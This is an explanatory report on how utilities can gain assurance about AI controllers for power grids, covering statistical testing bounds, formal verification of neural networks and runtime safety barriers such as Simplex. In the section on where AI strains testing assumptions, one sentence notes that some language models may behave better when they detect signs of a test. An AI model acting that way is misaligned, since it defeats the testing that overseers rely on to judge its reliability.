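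**Simulation.** A simulated grid does react, and engineers can subject it to as many storms and short circuits as they like. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tested AI controllers on a simulated grid with 59 lines and 37 loads, and ended a run early if overloads made the grid collapse. But a simulation contains only the problems that somebody put into it. A simulation that assumed data centers' demand was steady would not have predicted the sudden loss of demand in Northern Virginia in July 2026.

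In **hardware-in-the-loop** testing, engineers connect the AI to real devices and simulate only the grid around them. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a voltage controller that researchers tested this way with commercial inverters and battery hardware. According to Sandia Lab News, computer simulations can miss communication problems that appear when software exchanges data with real equipment. The disadvantage is that real devices run in real time, so engineers can't test a thousand days of operation in an afternoon.

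**Shadow operation.** The AI receives live measurements and calculates commands, which the utility records but does not carry out. This tests the AI on the current grid, including missing and faulty readings, at no risk. It suits the neural-network relay well, because engineers can compare each decision with what the existing relay did. It suits the battery controller less well, because after an hour the battery's charge would differ from what it would have been under the AI, and the AI would be responding to a charge level it would not have produced.

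In **limited live operation**, the AI controls real equipment within tight limits, such as 0.5 MW of the battery's 5 MW. Engineers can now see how it responds to the effects of its own commands. They still can't see what a hundred such batteries would do together, and they can't stage a real emergency as a test.

### How rare is rare enough?

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The limit is a probability of failure each time the function is needed if that is no more than about once a year, and a rate per hour if the function is needed more often or continuously. Utilities don't normally assign a SIL to a battery's trading software or a line relay, but the levels are useful for comparison.

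In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculated how long a failure-free record must be to support each level's upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
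| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

These figures follow from the chance that a system passes every trial. If it fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the largest p at which the system would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. This value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An engineer who has seen n trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

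Thirty trials without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 10, and 30,000 support a claim of at most one in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so a system that has failed once needs about 47,000 trials to support the one in 10,000 claim.

Testing works well for modest claims. Suppose the switching assistant drafts steps for 1,000 past repairs, and experienced operators find nothing wrong with any of them. The utility can be fairly confident that no more than three drafts in 1,000 are bad. At 2,000 repairs a year, that could mean up to six bad drafts, so the utility would need other protection for its crews, but it would know roughly how many bad drafts its operators would have to catch.

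The battery controller's record is easier to misread, because a low rate of harm per command can still mean frequent harm. At 900 commands an hour, the controller would send about a million in 46 days. If all of them were harmless, the bound would be three harmful commands in a million, which allows one about every 15 days. Counting days instead of commands gives the same answer, since 3/46 is about 1/15.

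The relay needs separate tests for missed short circuits and for false trips. If its line has one short circuit a year, waiting for 30,000 real ones would take 30,000 years. A computer could simulate that many in under nine hours at one per second. To show that false trips happen less than once in ten years, the utility would need to run the relay for 30 years without a false trip, or run 30 similar relays for one year without any.

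### The original argument

Statisticians knew about this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should give the program only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify 50% confidence that the program will run for another thousand, and very little confidence that it will run for another million.

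Fixing the faults that testing finds improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

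Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, engineers testing a single copy would expect to run it for more than 1.1 million years before seeing one failure.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their earlier work set a fixed limit on what testing can support, though readers sometimes take it to mean that testing can never support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000. What testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful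 case, though probably not in all.

Fast computers have extended what testing can show about systems that act on demand, as in the relay example. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. After 30,000 simulated faults without a failure, an engineer should probably worry more about errors in the simulator than about whether the system passed by chance.

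Requirements have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a reactor design proposed for Britain had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion trials without a failure.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognizes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. Instead, it recommends methods for developing the software. A SIL 4 label on software may therefore rest largely on written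 evidence that the developers followed a good process.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are independent, real operation resembles the test, the system stays the same and somebody notices every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that developers who simply "put in the numbers" from past operation usually can't draw the conclusion they want, because these conditions don't hold.

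Software can give independent trials if it returns to the same starting state after each use, as many protection systems do. The relay could too, if engineers clear its memory after every fault. An AI agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs doesn't, because one misunderstanding can spoil the next fifty jobs. The battery controller's 46 clean days might not be independent either, because they might all have had summer weather. If the danger comes in winter, they would be close to a single trial.

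Ladkin and Littlewood require the mix of inputs in future use to be identical to the mix in the test, not just similar. In their example, one rare combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode, and it stops doing its normal job. Nobody could predict this from years of ordinary records. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

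AI makes such surprises more likely, because nobody can read a neural network's program to see which inputs matter. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR illustrates how a classifier can be right on every example tested but wrong on an input that lies between two of them. An attacker will look for those inputs. Language models add another difficulty, since some may behave better when they detect signs of a test.

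The 3/n bound assumes that engineers notice every failure. They would find it hard to overlook a short circuit that the AI missed. But a battery that charged at the wrong moment may show up only as a slightly larger frequency error, which engineers could blame on something else. To find the mistake, the utility would have to reconstruct what the AI did, and Wilden's expert says most utilities could not. If engineers overlook half of the failures, a record that looks clean is much weaker evidence of safety than the bound implies.

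### Can other evidence shorten the test?

A utility usually has some evidence about a relay before testing it, such as the performance of the vendor's earlier products or an analysis of the design. Suppose this evidence makes engineers 90% sure that the relay misses no more than one fault in 10,000, and they believe that otherwise it misses one in 100. After 300 trials without a miss, they could be more than 99% sure that the relay has the lower miss rate, because a relay with the higher rate would probably have missed a fault by then.

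If a bad relay would instead miss one fault in 5,000, only twice the target, the same 300 trials would leave the engineers about 90% sure, as they were at the start. Short tests are almost useless for exposing a system that is slightly worse than expected, though they are good at exposing one that is far worse. Littlewood and Strigini found the same with a program that had to run for a million hours. After a 1,000-hour test, only an observer who had essentially believed beforehand that the program could meet this requirement would believe it afterwards.

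That initial belief therefore needs good evidence, and a vendor's track record is weaker evidence than it appears. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, there is still a one in ten chance that the next product falls short. They think even this is probably optimistic, because new products are seldom as similar to old ones as the formula assumes.

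Running many identical units at once can shorten the calendar time. Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies would cut their 1.1 million years to 114. A hundred batteries would collect the 3 million hours for SIL 2 in less than three and a half years, although SIL 4 would still take more than 340. Adding units works well for faults that strike them separately, such as a failing sensor, but badly for a mistake in the shared AI that a particular grid disturbance triggers. All hundred batteries experience the same grid conditions at once, so a calm day with all of them is closer to one test for that mistake than to a hundred.

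### What grid trials have measured

Much of the early public testing of AI for grid control took place in competitions. From 2019, the French transmission operator RTE ran a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which contestants wrote software to keep a simulated grid running as demand changed and lines failed. The contests gave researchers a common test and a free simulator that they still use. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on RTE's simulation framework with help from grid operators, reports that existing methods struggle with the long-term goals and hard physical limits of real grids.

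*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* uses the 59-line grid from the 2021 contest. Each run lasts at most 200 steps of five minutes, or just under 17 hours. Even if the simulation were perfect, completing 1,000 such runs without a collapse would still be consistent with a collapse about every seven and a half months of operation.

Trials outside simulation have mostly measured benefits. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It shows operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each, and leaves the decision to them. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (Fukuzawa, 2026) reports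 that Chubu Electric in Japan has used AI to help operators control voltage since May 16, 2023. Even if the system had never failed in those roughly 31,000 hours, that would only show that it fails less than about once in 10,000 hours. SIL 1 requires a failure rate ten times lower.

The clearest example of closed-loop use is in Switzerland. Steiner describes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* how the national grid operator, Swissgrid, turned an advisory tool into an "Optimizer Autopilot" between January and May 2025. The AI predicts how much balancing energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators regularly check the results. Operators had been skeptical of the advisory version and hardly used it, so Swissgrid brought in interns to help increase its use. A high usage rate shows that staff accept a tool, but it doesn't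 show that the tool's choices are safe.

Swissgrid (2026) reports that activations of secondary control energy, one type of balancing energy, fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. It credits the AI with part of this fall, but solar forecasts also improved, and Swissgrid was still introducing the autopilot for some of the period. In its annual results, Swissgrid (2026) also attributes part of a drop in procurement costs, from 684.5 million to 462.6 million francs, to the autopilot. These results are good reasons to use the system, but they don't show how often it activates the wrong energy or what it does on a day unlike any in its data. The company has evidently looked at hard cases, since the agenda of Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) includes a talk called "Optimizer under Stress".

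A British trial did publish a count to which the 3/n rule can be applied. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated grid events over five days in December 2025, in which software had to adjust the power use of 96 processors in a London data center. The software reached the requested level every time. With 200 clean trials, the bound is 1.5%, so at one request a day the software could still fail about five times a year. That may be acceptable for a data center that helps to smooth peaks, but not for equipment that must prevent a blackout. The bound also holds only if five December days at one site represent all later use.

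Few failure counts from shadow trials on real grids appear to have been published. This is unfortunate, because shadow trials cost little and could give other utilities evidence that savings figures can't.

### Why an update resets the evidence

All of these bounds apply only to the version that was tested. If a vendor retrains the relay's neural network, millions of its learned numbers may change, so the 30,000 clean trials can't establish that the new version is as reliable, though it may well be better.

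A utility may not even know that the AI has changed. Under CIP-010, NERC's cybersecurity standard for configuration changes, a utility compares covered systems with a recorded baseline, which typically includes the operating system, installed software and security patches. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing this baseline. For example, if the switching assistant's language model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can replace it without changing any files on the utility's computers. The utility would then receive drafts from a model that nobody there has tested, even though its CIP-010 records would still be in order.

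Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells advice on these standards, lists other changes that may never go through a utility's approval process. A vendor can switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee can connect an approved tool to a new data source. Either can alter what the AI does as much as a new model would.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a utility can collect. A model that the vendor replaces every month never has more than about 730 hours of operation. Even a month without failures supports only the claim that the model fails no more than once every ten days on average. A utility can do better if its contract requires the vendor to keep the version fixed until the utility accepts a new one. It can then run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs and have engineers examine every case where the outputs differ.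 It should also keep some test cases secret from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

Test results can become outdated even if the AI is never updated, because the grid also changes. Planners can easily detect this with the load-forecasting tool, since they see its error every day, and they can set an error level at which they stop using it. The relay could become much less reliable with almost no warning. If its chance of missing a short circuit rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a line with one short circuit a year would still run for an average of 100 years before the first miss. Such a rise is plausible, because solar plants and batteries feed much less current into a short circuit than spinning generators do, and a relay trained before they were built may not recognize the fault. Engineers would have to simulate the changed grid and retest the relay each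 time a large plant nearby opened or closed.

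## What can be proved about a neural network that controls power equipment?

If a neural network is small and someone can state exactly what it must never do, engineers can often prove that no input in a chosen range, including one chosen by an attacker, will make it do that. The calculation often takes only minutes or hours, so engineers can repeat it each time a vendor retrains the network. But the proof covers only the stated rule, and today's tools can't handle the large language model behind a switching assistant.

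### How a proof works

Suppose the battery controller is a neural network that reads the battery's charge and the grid's frequency and sends a new set point every four seconds. The utility wants proof that the controller will never drain the battery below 1 MWh. Formal verification takes four steps.

1. Engineers choose the range of inputs that the proof will cover, such as every charge from 1 to 10 MWh and every frequency from 59 to 61 Hz.
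2. They write the specification. The network outputs only set points, so they have to turn the 1 MWh limit into a rule about set points. At its full 5 MW, the battery loses about 0.0056 MWh in four seconds. The rule can therefore be that the network never orders a discharge when the charge is below 1.006 MWh.
3. They encode the network, which means writing its calculations as equations and inequalities that a solver can handle.
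4. The solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. It may find one, called a counterexample, which engineers can check by running the network on it. It may prove that none exists. Or it may run out of time and leave the question open.

*E-Globe* (2026) uses a solver to look for the network's worst output, the one with the smallest safety margin anywhere in the input range. If that margin is zero or positive, the network passes, and the size of the margin shows how close the network came to failing.

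### Encoding a neuron exactly

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers and adds the results to get a total, z. In the most common design, it then outputs y = max(0, z), a function called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output is zero when z is negative and equals z otherwise, so its graph bends at zero.

Solvers that work with straight lines can't represent that bend directly. A *mixed-integer* encoding gets around this by adding a switch, b, that must be either 0 or 1. If L is the lowest value z can take and U the highest, with L below zero and U above it, these inequalities describe the neuron:

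- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ U × b
- y ≤ z − L × (1 − b)

The inequalities force y = z when b is 1 and y = 0 when b is 0. The encoding is exact, so a solver that finishes its search gives the true answer. If z can never change sign, the neuron needs no switch, so engineers try to calculate tight values of L and U beforehand.

The number of switches makes the problem hard. A network with 300 neurons that each need a switch has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good solver can rule out huge groups of them at once, but not always. *E-Globe* points out that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

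### Faster methods and weaker answers

*Bound propagation* avoids the switches. It calculates limits on what each neuron can output, layer by layer, from the inputs to the final result. This is much faster, but the limits can be too loose to prove anything. For example, let x be any number between 0 and 1, and let a tiny network calculate:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The specification requires y to stay below 0.7. The simplest kind of bound propagation uses intervals. Since x − 0.5 is never more than 0.5, the first ReLU outputs at most 0.5, and so does the second. Adding the two limits gives an upper bound of 1.0 on y, which is above 0.7, so the proof fails.

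The network does meet the specification, and the proof failed only because the interval method was weak. One ReLU reaches 0.5 only when x is 1, and the other only when x is 0, so they can't both reach it at once. The output y is the distance between x and 0.5, so its true maximum is 0.5, which an exact solver would find. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.4, the exact solver would have returned a real violation, such as x = 0, where y is 0.5.

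A family of methods called CROWN does better by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from 0 at z = L to U at z = U. In the example, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.5x and 0.5(1 − x), which add to 0.5 for every x. CROWN can therefore prove the property without any switches. This works because both lines are written in terms of the same x. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the real function accumulate, and the result may again be too loose.

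*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) explains how later versions narrow those gaps. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest limit. β-CROWN splits the problem into cases in which a neuron is either on or off, and handles each case separately. GenBaB extends the splitting to curved functions, including the quadratic equations that govern power flow. With unlimited time, splitting would settle every question, so the usual obstacle in practice is the time limit.

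The choice of method matters in practice too. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared two verification tools on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. On 20 questions about one safety property, a commercial tool's interval method found three violations but did not prove that the property held in any case. Their own tighter method also found three violations, and it proved that the property held in 10 other cases. It took an average of 0.69 seconds per question, compared with 0.06 for the interval method. A utility told that a network is "not verified" should therefore ask which method the vendor used before rejecting the network.

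### Results on power grids

Verification work on power systems began with networks that judge whether a grid is secure. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying such networks. The mixed-integer encoding let them determine which ranges of inputs a network would classify as safe or unsafe, and find inputs that would fool it. They used test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses. The tests covered whether a grid could survive the loss of any single component and whether small disturbances would die out.

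Later research studied networks that recommend how to run the grid. Operators have to choose generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading anything, a calculation called optimal power flow. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster than standard software, but the approximation may break a limit. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) calculated guaranteed worst cases for grids of up to 300 buses, and these were up to ten times worse than those found by conventional testing. The worst predictions occurred at the edges of the range of inputs used in training, where a test set of typical days would contain few examples. Training a network on a wider range of inputs than it will meet in service made its worst cases less severe.

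Giraud and colleagues also used the verifier during training. Each time they adjusted the network, they penalized it for the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out. Their networks covered the full alternating-current equations, with each load anywhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The table gives results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Violations are in *per unit*, where 1 is the normal voltage.

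| Test grid | Neurons in each of three hidden layers | Proved ceiling on voltage violations, ordinary training | Proved ceiling, training with CROWN | Worst violation in 5,000 test cases, training with CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the ceiling. On a 230-kilovolt line, a ceiling of 53 per unit would allow a violation of more than 12 million volts. A ceiling that high probably reflects loose bounds and a five-minute time limit more than the network's behavior. After training with CROWN, the worst voltage on the 793-bus grid could be between 0.05 and 0.35 per unit outside its limit, or about 12 to 80 kilovolts on the same line. "Verified" here means that the researchers proved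 a ceiling on the violation, which doesn't guarantee that the network keeps voltages within their limits. Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

The one complete guarantee was for line overloads on the 57-bus grid, where the ceiling fell from 10.96 to zero. No combination of loads in the range can make the neural network choose a state that overloads a line. The remaining violations of generator limits matter less, because ordinary software can cut an excessive set point back to the generator's limit. Voltages and line flows cannot simply be cut back this way, because they follow from the physics of the whole grid.

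The network's design also limits what anyone can prove about it. Giraud and colleagues tested a second design that predicts only generator settings and leaves a conventional program to work out the rest of the grid. That program repeats its calculation until the answer settles, and CROWN can't trace bounds through it. The researchers could therefore prove ceilings for the generators but not for the lines. A utility that wants a proof about line overloads should say so before the vendor chooses a design.

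### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 68 of 69 questions about optimal power flow. It proved 62 of the properties and found counterexamples to six. The questions concerned power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages, and the networks had between 4,000 and 680,000 learned parameters. A deliberately simple entry, which used CROWN without splitting problems into cases, proved only 17 of the properties, so splitting accounts for much of the progress.

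The 62 proofs are less reassuring for an operator than they look. The loads varied only around a pattern that already had a workable solution. The benchmark's designers also adjusted how much the loads varied and how large a violation was permitted, based on how easily a simple search could find a counterexample. This makes for a good contest, but a real grid's limits depend on what its equipment can withstand.

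Verification of less conventional networks is at an earlier stage. Tumlin and colleagues verified *graph neural networks*, which suit power systems because they follow the layout of the grid. They checked ten cases for each of three designs on a 24-bus grid, with input changes no larger than 0.01. They call this a feasibility demonstration and don't claim it would work on a large grid.

### Proofs about what happens next

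All of these power-flow results concern a single moment. But a controller acts repeatedly, and each command changes the conditions it will face next. To prove that the controller keeps equipment safe over time, engineers have to analyze the neural network together with a mathematical model of the equipment.

One set of 80 questions in the competition asked whether a controller would keep a small drone stable. The network had 275 learned numbers and six inputs, and the two best tools settled every question. They also settled all 12 questions about safety in other control tasks, which had two to six changing quantities and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 learned numbers. A battery controller that tracks charge, frequency and a few other quantities might be no harder to check if the vendor keeps its network small.

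A whole grid has far more changing quantities. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) trained nine small networks that together calculate a kind of energy for a grid. If this energy never rises after a fault, the grid should settle down, much as a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. For grids that initially had 6 to 15 buses, a solver checked this condition over the whole range of inputs. For grids of 50 buses or more, that would have taken too much computing, so the researchers checked random samples instead.

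Han and colleagues argue that success on enough small and medium grids means a rigorous guarantee for the medium ones is "almost assured". This is somewhat persuasive because the same nine networks serve grids of every size, but it is still an extrapolation. Their final check used 100 million samples for each large grid. By the 3/n rule for testing, a check with no failures supports a failure rate below 3 in 100 million, but only for conditions drawn in the same random way. An unusual fault or an attacker might produce quite different conditions.

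Their work on microgrids, small networks that can run on their own, relied entirely on sampling. It shows that a stability rule trained on a small network may not work on a larger one. A rule trained on a 4-bus microgrid made no mistakes there, but on a 123-bus microgrid, only 7% of the cases it classed as stable were stable. A rule trained on the 123-bus microgrid did work on the smaller ones, but it passed its final check only in the 412th round of training, and every extra attempt gives a rule another chance to pass by luck.

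A year later, researchers were still using sampling instead of proof for large grids. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) uses formal verification for small systems and empirical checks for large ones. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) retrains its networks until sampling finds no more counterexamples, and concludes that the conditions hold "almost surely". A utility should read such phrases as test results, possibly very good ones, rather than as proofs.

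### Where the specification and the world differ

The battery specification above doesn't cover frequency, so a controller could satisfy it and still charge at full power when the grid is short of electricity. The specification also assumes that a new command arrives every four seconds. If a message gets lost and the battery keeps discharging for a minute, it uses more than 0.08 MWh. A battery that started just above the threshold would then fall well below 1 MWh, even though the proof is correct.

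The same problem appears in the optimal power flow results. Giraud and colleagues did not verify whether each individual load gets the power it needs. On the 793-bus grid, training the network with CROWN made it provably better on every limit they verified, but its average score for matching active power demand at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

The input range deserves as much attention as the rule. The ceilings that Giraud and colleagues proved fell steadily as they narrowed the range of loads, so a vendor could obtain a more impressive proof just by covering fewer conditions. A proof for Texas that covered loads only up to what planners considered an extreme winter peak would not have covered the storm of February 2021.

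A proof that includes the grid's behavior also depends on the model of the grid. The model that Han and colleagues use for large grids ignores power losses in the lines. It tracks the angles and speeds of generators but treats voltage levels as fixed, so an energy function proved correct for it wouldn't rule out a collapse driven by rising voltage, like the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Han and colleagues expect their method can handle more detailed models, though the calculations would presumably take longer.

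Sensor error is easier to deal with, as long as engineers know how large it can be. If the charge reading can be off by up to 0.1 MWh, the specification can forbid any discharge when the reading is below 1.106 MWh. This covers ordinary error, but not a sensor that has failed completely or an attacker who sends false readings.

For some uses, nobody can write the specification that the utility wants. To prove that a load forecast is accurate, engineers would already need to know tomorrow's demand. The neural-network relay must trip for every short circuit, but there is no exact description of every electrical signal that a short circuit can produce. Engineers could still prove something narrower, such as that no measurement error of up to 1% would stop the relay from tripping for any of 10,000 recorded short circuits. This would guard against noise and small manipulations, but not against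 a short circuit that resembles none of the recordings.

The switching assistant is the hardest case. It turns text into a plan, and the rule is roughly that the plan must be safe for the crew and the grid today. An engineer can't express that as a short list of inequalities about the model's inputs and outputs. The model is also too large to verify. The biggest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million learned numbers, and it classified images. One set of image-recognition questions used transformers, the design behind language models, but its creators kept them to about 76,000 learned numbers or fewer because transformers are hard to verify. Tumlin and colleagues' tool doesn't yet handle networks that use attention, the central mechanism in transformers, or that generate output one piece at a time.

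For networks too large to verify, Tumlin and colleagues offer a probabilistic check. From 9,230 samples, it can establish with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of new inputs will produce outputs inside a calculated set. Engineers can then check whether that set contains any unsafe outputs. However, if a controller sends 900 commands an hour, nearly one an hour could still fall outside the set. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, so it has much the same weakness as ordinary testing.

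### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verification tools can have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organizers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. An invalid counterexample mostly wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof could lead an operator to put an unsafe network into service. To catch false proofs, the competition includes some networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

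Many verification methods also introduce error by assuming exact numbers, when computers round them. Ladner and colleagues warn that when an output is extremely close to a limit, the verification result can depend on how the computer does the calculation. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving that the output stays within a slightly stricter limit than they need.

Vendors may also compress a network to fit on a cheap chip, which changes its learned numbers slightly. Tumlin and colleagues tested whether such changes would alter an image classifier's answers. With errors equivalent to storing one layer's numbers in 8 bits, they proved that 69 of 100 answers would stay the same, compared with only 13 using an older method. Their method doesn't yet cover rounding in the chip's own calculations. The utility should ask for a proof about the compressed network that will run, not the original.

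It would be safer if the tool wrote out its proof so that a separate, simpler program could check every step. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Today, when a tool reports that no counterexample exists, engineers mostly have to trust it or run a second tool.

### Proving the software around the network

A real battery controller also contains ordinary software that reads the sensors, passes the readings to the network and sends out the set point. Programmers wrote this code line by line, so engineers can usually state what each part should do. They have been proving that code does what it should for decades, although the work can be extremely expensive.

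The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs can do with a computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years, an effort that a vendor of battery controllers would hardly consider.

AI could make such work cheaper. If a language model writes a proof that a computer can check, nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

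A vendor could also prove something narrower than seL4's developers did. For example, it could prove that no message up to a set size can cause a memory error in the code that reads messages from the network. Attackers commonly exploit memory errors to take over computers, so a utility could reasonably ask for such a proof.

AI is already helping to build tools for verifying neural networks. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, close behind α,β-CROWN, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Better tools will make it possible to verify larger networks, but they won't be able to prove a property that no one has specified.

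Even if a vendor verified every line of the battery's ordinary code, the controller would still send whatever set point the neural network produced, including a harmful one. Proving that the network's set points are safe is also not enough if a software bug can make the controller send yesterday's command. The best thing to verify may be a short conventional program that checks each set point before it reaches the battery, because engineers can specify exactly what that program must do and its small size makes the proof easier.

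## Can a simple barrier make an unproven AI acceptable?

A simple barrier can make an unproven AI acceptable if engineers can specify exactly what harm it must prevent, the equipment has a safe fallback, and the AI and the barrier are unlikely to fail together. The utility then needs strong evidence that the barrier works, which may be a page of conventional code, and much less evidence about the neural network behind it. But a barrier prevents only the harm its designers had in mind, so one that keeps a battery from overcharging may still let it charge at the worst time for the grid.

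### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, performs well but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simpler and more dependable but usually performs less well. A safety monitor checks whether the high-performance controller can safely keep control and switches to the safe controller if it can't.

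Engineers first used Simplex to test new complex controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update software while it was running. It still suits that purpose. When a vendor retrains a neural network, the utility's earlier test results no longer apply, but a proof about the barrier remains valid if it covers every command the network could send.

A *safety filter* changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires, instead of taking control away from the AI. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters can need a lot of computing, because many solve an optimization problem at every step, and that they can *chatter*, or flip rapidly between commands. The paper recommends Simplex for equipment with little computing power and little time. For a single battery, though, the filter's calculation is one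 line of arithmetic.

A barrier also depends on the kinds of evidence it supplements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a scheme in which testing helps engineers set the thresholds at which the monitor steps in, and formal verification supplies the limits the monitor enforces.

### Staying inside a safe set

Engineers have to define "safe" precisely enough for a short program to check. They do this with a *safe set*, the conditions from which the barrier can always keep the equipment within its limits. The barrier lets a command through only if the equipment will still be in the safe set afterwards. If the equipment starts in the safe set and every command meets this condition, it will stay there.

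The safe set is often smaller than the range of conditions that the limits allow. Suppose a reservoir's inlet gate takes ten minutes to close, and the water is an inch below its limit and rising fast. The level is still allowed, but nobody can close the gate in time, so this condition is already outside the safe set. *Safety Filter for Limiting the Current of Grid-Forming Matrix Modular Multilevel Converters* (2025) makes the same distinction for a device that connects power sources to the grid.

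A *control barrier function* turns the idea into a formula. Engineers choose a quantity, h, that measures how much room is left before the equipment reaches the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, give the general condition, which in its simplest form is:

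rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The AI may use up the room quickly when there is plenty, but must use it up more slowly as it shrinks. At the limit, h is zero, so the room may not shrink any further. A larger α lets the equipment approach its limit faster but leaves less margin for delays.

### The battery at 88 percent

Suppose the hypothetical 10 MWh battery is 88% full and must not go above 90%. The barrier treats each command as if it will stay in force for five minutes, in case later messages get lost. *STEMS* (2025), a research system for managing energy in buildings, predicts a battery's charge with a formula that works here too, if engineers ignore losses:

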